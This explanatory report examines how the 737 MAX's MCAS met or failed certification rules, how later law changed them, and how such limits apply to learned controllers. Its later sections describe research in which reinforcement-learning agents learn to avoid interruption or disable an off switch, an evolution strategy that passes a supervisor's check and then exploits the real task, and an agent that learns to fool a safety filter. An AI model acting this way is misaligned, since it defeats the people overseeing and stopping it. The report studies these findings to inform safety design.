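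Section 25.671 covers the whole flight control system, including trim. The version that applied to the MAX required the aircraft to be capable of continued safe flight and landing, without exceptional piloting skill or strength, after any single failure other than a jam. Jams had separate provisions. Probable malfunctions were allowed to have only minor effects, and pilots had to be able to counteract them readily.

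Under Section 25.1309, the general rule on system safety, any failure that would prevent continued safe flight had to be extremely improbable, and any other failure that reduced the capability of the aircraft or crew had to be improbable. Whether a system complied depended on how severe the manufacturer judged each failure to be and how it calculated the probability.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found an unusual step in that calculation for MCAS. Boeing rated one false activation case as hazardous, for which the limit is 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. This case concerned the operational flight envelope, a set of conditions outside routine flight. The assessment multiplied the probability of the fault by 10⁻³ because an airliner is seldom in those conditions. The fault itself could then occur as often as

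10⁻⁷ ÷ 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁴

per hour. With the illustrative sensor error rate used earlier, 10⁻⁵ per hour, a single vane would pass easily. Without the extra factor, it would miss the limit by a factor of 100.

The panel considers the 10⁻³ figure a tool for choosing flight-test cases, not a number to use in safety calculations. Multiplying the two probabilities also assumes that the fault and the flight conditions are independent, but a false MCAS command can itself take an aircraft out of routine flight, as happened on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302.

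Section 25.1302, on crew error, fits the reset problem best. It requires that trained pilots be able to do their tasks safely with the equipment they use. Pilots must be able to see how their actions affect the aircraft and its systems if safety depends on it. The equipment must also behave predictably and let the crew intervene in a way that suits the task. On the original MAX, releasing the trim switch started the countdown to another nose-down command, and nothing in the cockpit showed this.

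Boeing did not identify MCAS as subject to section 25.1302, and the panel found that MCAS was never assessed against it. The panel thinks the rule should apply to the cockpit as a whole. The trim switch was equipment for the crew's use, even if a manufacturer could argue that MCAS was not because it had no controls or displays.

| Section | Did it cover MCAS? | Weakness with repeated commands |
|---|---|---|
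| 25.1329(l), autopilot override | Almost certainly not | Covers force on the controls, not the release of a switch |
| 25.672, stability augmentation | Yes | Paragraph (b) covers only the initial counteraction |
| 25.671, flight controls | Yes | The analyst may consider one command instead of the series |
| 25.1309, system safety | Yes | The result depends on the severity class |
| 25.1302, crew error | Yes, on the panel's reading | Boeing did not apply it to MCAS |

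Another rule, section 25.255, requires a test of how an aircraft handles when it is out of trim. Boeing tested an error of 0.6 degrees, the amount the pilots' electric trim produces in three seconds at 0.2 degrees per second. Three seconds at MCAS's faster rate would have given 0.81 degrees. A full MCAS command was 2.5 degrees, about four times the error Boeing tested.

The panel also said that MCAS and related functions may have been acting as a stall identification system, which shows pilots that the aircraft has stalled. In certification tests, a natural drop of the nose counts as a sign of a stall, but on the MAX the stabilizer's movement seemed to be causing the drop. If these functions were acting as a stall identification system, a design that one failure could trigger would not have been acceptable under FAA guidance. The panel could not settle the question with the data it had.

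### Did the original design break the rules?

*Original 737 Max Design Non-compliances with 14 CFR Part 25*, an unsigned and undated paper on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, matches the safety issues that the FAA identified in 2020 with certification rules. It argues that MCAS's reliance on one sensor, its repeated commands and its unlimited total movement broke sections 25.671, 25.672 and 25.1309.

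There is a straightforward case that the aircraft did not meet section 25.671, which requires it to be capable of continued safe flight after a single failure. In each of two crashes, one faulty vane led to a series of trim movements that the crew did not survive. Under Boeing's assumptions the aircraft did comply, because pilots who fully restore the trim after every command can keep control without exceptional skill. The first argument is stronger, because the FAA found that several commands together could exceed what the elevator could counter, and crews facing a false stick shaker and conflicting airspeeds could not be relied on to restore the trim fully each time.

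The paper also suggests that a vane failure is "probable", in which case section 25.671 would have allowed it only minor effects. This is harder to establish, because a vane error rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour is on the border between probable and remote, and real rates vary between designs.

The paper correctly cites the requirement in section 25.672 that the aircraft stay controllable after a single failure. Its criticism that the flight manual did not adequately describe the failure is weaker, because the passage it quotes requires the manual to describe the range of conditions in which the aircraft still meets the handling rules, not the failure itself.

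The paper also alleges that the missing AOA DISAGREE alert broke four rules on crew information. The FAA maintains that the lack of this alert was not in itself an unsafe condition, but it required the alert on all MAX aircraft because the revised crew procedures rely on it.

The paper makes a better point about the computer fault that investigators discovered during the redesign. The FAA classified this fault as "extremely remote", a category that allows failures up to 100 times as often as the limit for catastrophic ones. The original design could therefore have exceeded the catastrophic limit by up to 100 times, unless assessors assumed that pilots would respond in time.

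In describing these issues, the FAA does not name a rule that the original MCAS broke. But its review did find that the stabilizer trim wires were too close together to meet section 25.1707, a 2007 standard that applied to the MAX but not to earlier 737s. The FAA required Boeing to reroute the wires in 12 areas to comply.

The FAA approved both the original MCAS and its redesign under essentially the same rules, because it held the redesign to the MAX's existing certification rules instead of a stricter set. This suggests that the main problem was how Boeing and the FAA applied the rules, especially what they assumed about how pilots would respond.

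### The Joint Authorities Technical Review

The review panel had 28 specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, and was led by Christopher Hart, a former NTSB chairman. It submitted its findings in October 2019. Its members did not have to agree on the recommendations. They had only a few months and limited access to some information, but they examined Boeing's certification documents directly.

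The panel's broadest finding was that a complex aircraft can comply with every rule and still be unsafe, because regulations cannot cover every way its systems might interact. The panel also found that Boeing had relied on pilot action as the main protection against MCAS hazards before considering whether it could eliminate the hazards or protect against them with design features or warnings. This went against Boeing's own instructions for safe design.

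The panel recommended that the FAA re-examine every hazard rated "major" in which the crew's response is a key protection, to see whether it could be catastrophic. This recommendation addresses the root cause of the MCAS problem. Reviewers would start by considering what happens if the crew does not respond correctly, which would have drawn their attention to MCAS's repeated commands.

The panel also explained how the analysis missed the effect of a single faulty vane. Boeing had studied one worst case, in which one vane gave no reading and the other gave a false one. That combination was already catastrophic without MCAS, so Boeing did not update the analysis when it added the system. But MCAS made a single false reading, which was a much more likely failure, far more dangerous.

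The rules for modified aircraft contributed to this gap. They require a manufacturer to examine each change and the areas it affects. The MAX kept the previous 737's vanes, and MCAS did not affect them, so this examination did not cover them even though they affected MCAS. The panel proposed that reviews also cover the areas that affect a change.

MCAS was also new in using the stabilizer to change how the control column felt, whereas the rules were based on the assumption that the stabilizer was for trimming the aircraft. The panel believes that if FAA specialists had fully understood this, they would probably have required an issue paper, a formal record of how the manufacturer would show compliance. Writing it would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator.

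FAA specialists had little chance to see this because the descriptions of MCAS were scattered across several documents. The agency had also delegated much of the work to Boeing employees authorized to act on its behalf. It first kept the MCAS safety documents for its own review, then delegated those too. Boeing had about 1,500 such employees, while the FAA office overseeing them had 45 people. The panel does not object to delegation in principle, but believes FAA involvement would probably have made MCAS safer.

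### The 2020 Act and the 2024 system safety rule

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that, without a command from the crew, operates a safety-critical flight control function or changes the flight path or airspeed. They must also explain how the system works and how it can fail. Because the definition depends on what a system does, it would cover a function like the 737 MAX's MCAS whether or not the autopilot is on.

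The Act also requires the FAA to check the assumptions about human performance behind certain critical design features before it delegates their approval to a manufacturer's representatives. For MCAS, the FAA would have had to check the assumption that pilots would immediately recognize a malfunction and fully retrim the airplane. Such a check depends on good evidence about how crews respond, and there were still no reliable methods for measuring this when the Act passed.

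The FAA took longer to update its system safety rule, section 25.1309. The Joint Authorities Technical Review had criticized the agency for failing to update the rule as an advisory group had recommended in 2001, a delay that let manufacturers use what the review panel called "geriatric guidance". The FAA issued the new rule and guidance in August 2024.

Section 25.1309 now explicitly requires that no single failure be catastrophic, a principle previously found in guidance and other rules. It sets separate limits for hazardous and major failures, and requires manufacturers to eliminate significant hidden faults where practical or shorten the time they can remain hidden. The FAA revised section 25.671 at the same time.

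The new wording would not necessarily have stopped the original MCAS. The ban on single failures applies only to failures that the manufacturer rates as catastrophic, and Boeing rated a false activation in normal flight as major. Manufacturers may also still count on the crew to respond when they choose a rating. The rule is much clearer about what a catastrophic rating requires than about how to recognize when a series of seemingly minor events deserves one.

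### The 737 MAX 7 and MAX 10

The FAA certified the 737 MAX 7, the smallest 737 MAX, on 3 August 2026. According to the FAA (2026), the agency performed or directly reviewed much of the work on flight controls, safety assessments, human factors and crew alerts. It required updated flight control software, a revised alerting system and a new engine anti-ice system to prevent the engine inlet from overheating.

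The MAX 10, the largest model, followed on 20 October. AVweb describes it as the first commercial aircraft certified under the full requirements of the 2020 Act, but Congress had exempted it from one of them. The Act originally set a deadline of December 2022 for certifying airliners without a modern crew-alerting system. Both models were going to miss it, so Congress exempted them that month and required safety improvements across the MAX fleet in return.

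One of these improvements is an enhanced angle-of-attack system, which Congress called "synthetic". A computer calculates the angle of attack from other measurements, such as weight, airspeed and load factor, and can use the result to identify which of two disagreeing vanes is wrong.

The redesigned MCAS switches off when the vanes disagree, but a false high reading can still set off the stick shaker and corrupt the airspeed display. A third angle-of-attack value, calculated from other measurements, could help prevent such false warnings, provided that those measurements do not depend on the faulty vane.

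The other improvement lets pilots silence stall and overspeed warnings. A dedicated control avoids the risk of pulling the wrong circuit breaker, which was one of the FAA's reasons for refusing the pilots' unions' request in 2020. But it also makes it easier for a crew to silence a real warning they believe is false, the mistake the Trident's crew made when they disabled the stick pusher. The two improvements work best together because a third angle-of-attack value can help the crew judge whether a warning is real.

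AVweb reports that newly certificated 737s must have these protections from October 2027, and existing MAX aircraft by October 2029. Some MAX aircraft could fly without them for almost nine years after the MAX returned to service. In 2020, the FAA did not consider the protections necessary for safe flight, and the limits on MCAS already prevent the repeated commands that caused the accidents. The delay mainly prolongs the risk that a faulty vane will cause false warnings that distract a crew.

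US certification does not by itself allow airlines in other countries to fly the new models, because each model also needs approval from the authority in the country where an airline registers it. Foreign authorities make their own findings, as they did before the MAX returned to service.

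## Do the same limits work for systems that learn?

Limits on the size, rate, position and total of an automatic function's movements still work on a learned controller if separate, fixed software enforces them, regardless of how the controller chooses its commands. Checks that depend on reading the control logic do not. A controller can also learn to avoid interruption during training, a problem MCAS did not have.

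### What changes when a controller learns

MCAS followed rules that engineers had written, and anyone with the specification could have found the rule that let it act again. A learned controller is usually a neural network, which calculates its commands using thousands or millions of numbers adjusted during training, so no single line of code determines how it responds when an operator counteracts it. Engineers can test the network, but even ten inputs with ten values each have ten billion combinations, and further training can invalidate earlier results.

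Some controllers fall in between. The autopilot that Eraslan and colleagues used in their trials adjusts its gains, the factors that determine how strongly it responds, during flight. Engineers wrote the rule for these adjustments, so they can prove, under certain assumptions, that the aircraft's motion stays within bounds. But the rule works from the difference between the actual and intended motion. A pilot who pushed steadily against such an autopilot would keep that difference from closing, and the autopilot could respond by pushing harder. The trials did not include this situation.

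A limiter between the controller and the motor can cap the size of each movement and the total movement, whatever produced the command. But a controller that has reached its limit on the stabilizer might still pitch the aircraft another way, such as with thrust, so the limits also have to apply to the state of the whole vehicle.

### A trusted controller in reserve

Runtime assurance applies limits in this way. It pairs a complex controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple backup that engineers can. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe the general method, which works as follows in its simplest form:

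1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. A monitor predicts whether the backup could still recover the vehicle after that command.
3. If it could, the command goes through unchanged.
4. If it could not, the backup takes control.
5. The complex controller regains control when the vehicle meets a condition for switching back.

The monitor has to act before the vehicle breaks a limit. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but no controller can save it. If v is the car's speed and a its maximum braking, the distance to the wall has to be at least

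v² ÷ 2a

A car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. Suppose the monitor and brakes together take 0.3 seconds to respond, during which the learned controller could accelerate the car at 3 metres per second squared. The car would travel about 6 metres before braking and then need 27 to stop, so the monitor has to switch to braking with about 33 metres left. This calculation assumes the worst command the learned controller could give, so it holds however the controller was trained.

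Hobbs and colleagues note that verifying the safety mechanism therefore gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and engineers don't have to repeat it when that controller changes. The backup can also be much less capable than the main controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the two controllers don't have to do the same job. A backup that can only stop the car is enough if stopping is safe.

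Returning control to the learned controller raises the re-arming problem again. An unlatched system does this as soon as the vehicle is back in the safe region, so a controller that still heads for the wall will trigger the backup again almost at once. A latched system keeps the backup in control until the vehicle meets a separate release condition (a form of hysteresis), such as a larger distance from the wall.

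Repeated interventions are less of a problem here than they were with MCAS. If the model of the car is right, each intervention starts while the backup can still keep the car safe, so repeated interventions cannot add up to a crash. Limiting their number would be dangerous, because the learned controller could drive into the wall once the backup had reached the limit.

All of this depends on correct sensor data. A monitor with a stuck distance sensor could brake repeatedly on an empty road, leaving the driver with much the same problem as the MAX pilots. The monitor and backup therefore need independent sensors and an off switch of their own.

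### A flight test on a modified F-16

A runtime assurance system flew in September 2024 on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test experimental flight software. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports 14 test points over five flights at Edwards Air Force Base in California. A human pilot took the place of the untrusted controller and tried to break the limits.

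Their system, Guardrails, blends the pilot's command with the backup's instead of switching between them:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup

The weight λ is close to 0 when the aircraft is far from its limits and rises to 1 at the edge of the safe region. When λ is 0.25, a pilot command of 4 g and a backup command of 1 g combine to give 3.25 g. To find λ, the computer simulates the backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, from the aircraft's present state and measures how close the aircraft would come to a limit.

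In one test, the aircraft started just below 21,000 feet with a ceiling of 22,700 feet and a floor of 18,700 feet. The pilot tried to climb through the ceiling and then descend through the floor, but the aircraft stayed between them. In another test, the pilot pulled hard against a limit of 4 g. The system never commanded more than 4 g, but the measured load briefly exceeded the limits by fractions of a g.

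This small excess should not have occurred under the mathematical model. The real aircraft did not respond exactly as modeled, so a designer has to set the limits with some margin. The model also leaves out wind and treats the angle of attack as zero, so this version could not have protected the aircraft from a stall.

The researchers count all 14 tests as successes. If the tests were a random sample, the true failure rate could still be nearly 20 per cent. The proof, together with a real aircraft that behaved roughly as it predicted, is stronger evidence. Because the method does not depend on who or what gives the commands, it should also work with a learned controller, but the researchers did not test one in these flights.

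The designers wanted the blending to make the intervention so smooth that the pilot would feel no abrupt change, which may be a drawback. The test pilot knew about the system, but a pilot who did not might fail to notice that a computer had begun to alter the commands, just as the crews at Nagoya and off Shetland did not notice that the automation was opposing them.

### Aviation standards for learned functions

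ASTM International published F3269, a standard for runtime assurance, in 2017. It first covered unmanned aircraft, and the 2021 edition extended it to aircraft systems with complex functions in general. The standard is voluntary. A manufacturer can use it to support its case for approval, but the aviation authority decides whether the evidence is sufficient.

EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. The proposal covers systems trained on collected data that assist people or work with them as a team. EASA left more autonomous systems, and those that learn by trial and error, for later. A flight controller that kept learning in service would therefore fall outside the proposal.

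### How interruptions can bias what a system learns

Runtime assurance can block a bad command, but a controller that is still learning may also learn from the intervention. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and gradually learns to choose those that earn more. If interruptions reduce its reward, it may learn to avoid being interrupted.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it does, a person has to shut it down and bring it in, so it receives no reward. Its average reward for outdoor work falls to about 0.5, so it learns to stay inside, although its owner wanted the outdoor work done first.

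"Safely Interruptible Agents" (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) defines an agent as safely interruptible if, despite past interruptions, it eventually learns to act as though no more will occur. In the paper's framework, an operator interrupts the agent by pressing a button that temporarily replaces its chosen action with a safe one. Whether interruption biases the agent depends on how it calculates the value of an action.

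Q-learning, a standard method, updates the value of an action towards

reward + γ × (value of the best next action)

where γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Sarsa, another standard method, uses

reward + γ × (value of the action actually taken next)

Suppose going outside gives no immediate reward, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the robot can then either carry boxes, worth 10, or shut down, worth 2. Q-learning values going outside at 0.9 × 10 = 9, even if a person often shuts the robot down. Sarsa includes the shutdowns, so if they happen half the time, the average next value is 6 and going outside is worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. If staying inside is worth 7, the Q-learning robot goes out and the Sarsa robot stays in.

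Orseau and Armstrong correct Sarsa with a small change. The modified version updates values using an action drawn from the agent's own policy, whether or not a person then interrupts the agent.

### What the proof leaves out

The proof for Q-learning assumes a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and an agent that tries every action in every state over and over. If the button always worked, the agent might never try some of those actions, so the proof allows it to ignore some presses, with a probability that shrinks over time. Under one schedule that satisfies the proof, the chance of ignoring a press is 1/log t after t steps. After a million steps, the agent would still ignore about one press in 14. That may be acceptable during training in a simulation, but not for an emergency stop on a real machine.

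The guarantee also covers only the agent's long-run preferences, so it does not rule out bad behaviour early in training. An agent that is indifferent to interruption has no incentive to disable the button, but it may break the button by accident because it has no incentive to protect it either. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether methods that search directly for a good policy can have the same property. They also note that an agent with advance notice of an interruption should prepare for it, which may need a different solution.

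Indifference can also reduce the agent's reward. In one example, an agent that stays where nobody can interrupt it earns a total reward of 1.8. Another route would earn 2 without interruptions, but no more than 1.75 if at least half of the attempted interruptions succeed. An agent that only maximizes its reward therefore avoids the places where people can interrupt it.

### Later experiments

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a small simulated world in which an agent has to pass through a corridor where a person may stop it. The agent can also take a longer path to a button that disables the off switch. The learning algorithm Sarsa took account of interruptions, while Q-learning ignored them. The researchers thought this was because Sarsa learns about the policy it is following, whereas Q-learning can learn about the best policy while following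 another.

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that this explanation is incomplete. A version of Sarsa that they call virtual Sarsa still learns about its own policy, but assumes that its next action will not be altered. It ignores interruptions just as Q-learning does. Standard Sarsa, which they call empirical Sarsa, learns from the action actually taken. They also tested an evolution strategy, which tries many variants of a policy and builds on those that get the most reward.

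In one of their tests, the agent could drink whisky, which earned a small reward but made its later movements unreliable. In another, the agent chose between a simulated task and a real one, both with a flaw it could exploit for extra reward. When it chose the real task, a supervisor first ran its policy in the simulation and aborted the real task if the policy exploited the flaw there.

| Method | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? | Behaviour under the supervisor |
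|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes | Tries to exploit the real task; the supervisor stops it |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes | Same as Q-learning |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No | Chooses the simulated task and exploits it |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No | Behaves well in the simulation and exploits the real task |

The first two columns show a trade-off. The methods that leave the off switch alone ignore any change to their actions, so they also drink the whisky. A flight controller trained this way would not resist the pilot, but it might fail to allow for a damaged elevator.

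The evolution strategy's result is the most worrying for certification. The strategy earned the most reward by passing the supervisor's check and then behaving differently in the real task, and it did this in all 100 training runs. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning's failure is preferable because it makes the flaw obvious to the supervisor. The experiments used simple agents in tiny worlds, so they show that such behaviour can arise, but not how often it would in a large system.

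Langlois and Everitt also mention an experiment, published in 2018 by Saunders and colleagues, in which an agent learned to fool a filter that was supposed to block its dangerous actions. The filter was also a learned system. This is a good reason to build a runtime monitor from fixed rules that engineers can verify, and to keep it out of training.

Interruption becomes more complicated when several agents learn together, because stopping one changes what the others experience. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the definition of safe interruptibility to this case, where each agent can be interrupted separately. Agents that learn independently must also detect when an interruption has occurred, so that they can leave the affected observations out of their learning.

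### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to disregard or reverse the system's output and to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The EU has deferred these duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as managing critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products.

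The article suits machines that can halt safely, which an aircraft in flight cannot. It does not apply directly to aircraft, but the EU is to take its requirements into account when writing aviation rules. It also does not specify what should happen after the stop. A system that halted safely and then restarted by itself a few seconds later could arguably satisfy the wording, although it would have the same basic flaw as the original MCAS.

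The EU's Machinery Regulation, which replaces the 2006 directive from 20 January 2027, is more specific about learning. It covers machines with "self-evolving behaviour", which can change through machine learning. The control system must not take such a machine beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. The manufacturer must set limits on the safety functions, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during the learning phase. An independent body must assess machine-learning systems that perform safety functions.

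These requirements closely match the limits discussed for fixed automation. A defined movement space is an absolute position limit, and the ban on hazardous changes prevents learning from removing that limit. The regulation does not cover the bias that interruptions can cause, but a fixed boundary still protects people if the machine learns the wrong behavior.

### MCAS as an example in writing about AI

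Researchers often use the 737 MAX accidents as a warning about AI. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) proposes 14 design rules based on a review of 120 articles and feedback from practitioners. It cites MCAS to support the rule "Defer to People", which requires that users always be able to take full control.

The example only partly supports that rule. The MAX pilots could already switch MCAS off, but they lacked an explanation of what was happening and a lasting override. Three other rules fit the case better. They call for displays that show the system's mode clearly, let users predict what it will do next, and reveal when its reading of the world is wrong. "Defer to People" would also have supported the Colgan captain as he pulled against a stick pusher that was acting correctly.

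*Alert of the Second Decision-maker* (Wen, 2023) treats the MAX accidents as an example of "human-AI conflict", in which a person and a machine differ in what they observe, how they interpret it or what they do. This fits the accidents fairly well, since a false observation led to opposing actions. But Wen counts any system with a sensor, a controller and an actuator as AI, which would include a thermostat. The AI Act's narrower definition leaves out systems that only carry out rules written by people, so it would probably exclude MCAS.

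Wen also proposes measuring the severity of a conflict as eᵈ − 1, where d is the difference between the machine's observation and the person's. For the 21-degree error on Lion Air 610, the severity is about 1.3 billion with d in degrees but 0.44 with d in radians, so the formula can't be used without a standard scale. It also requires the person's observation, but the Lion Air pilots had no angle-of-attack gauge.

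The comparison between MCAS and learned systems holds best for how the function is deployed. A company could just as easily give a neural network too much authority, make it rely on a single sensor and leave operators knowing nothing about it.

Comparing learned systems to MCAS is misleading when writers describe MCAS as if it had been determined to win. MCAS did not learn from the pilots' resistance or try to get around it, and Boeing could correct the software's reset rule directly. A learned controller that resisted its operator might have no such rule to correct, and retraining it could produce a different form of resistance that the old tests would not detect.
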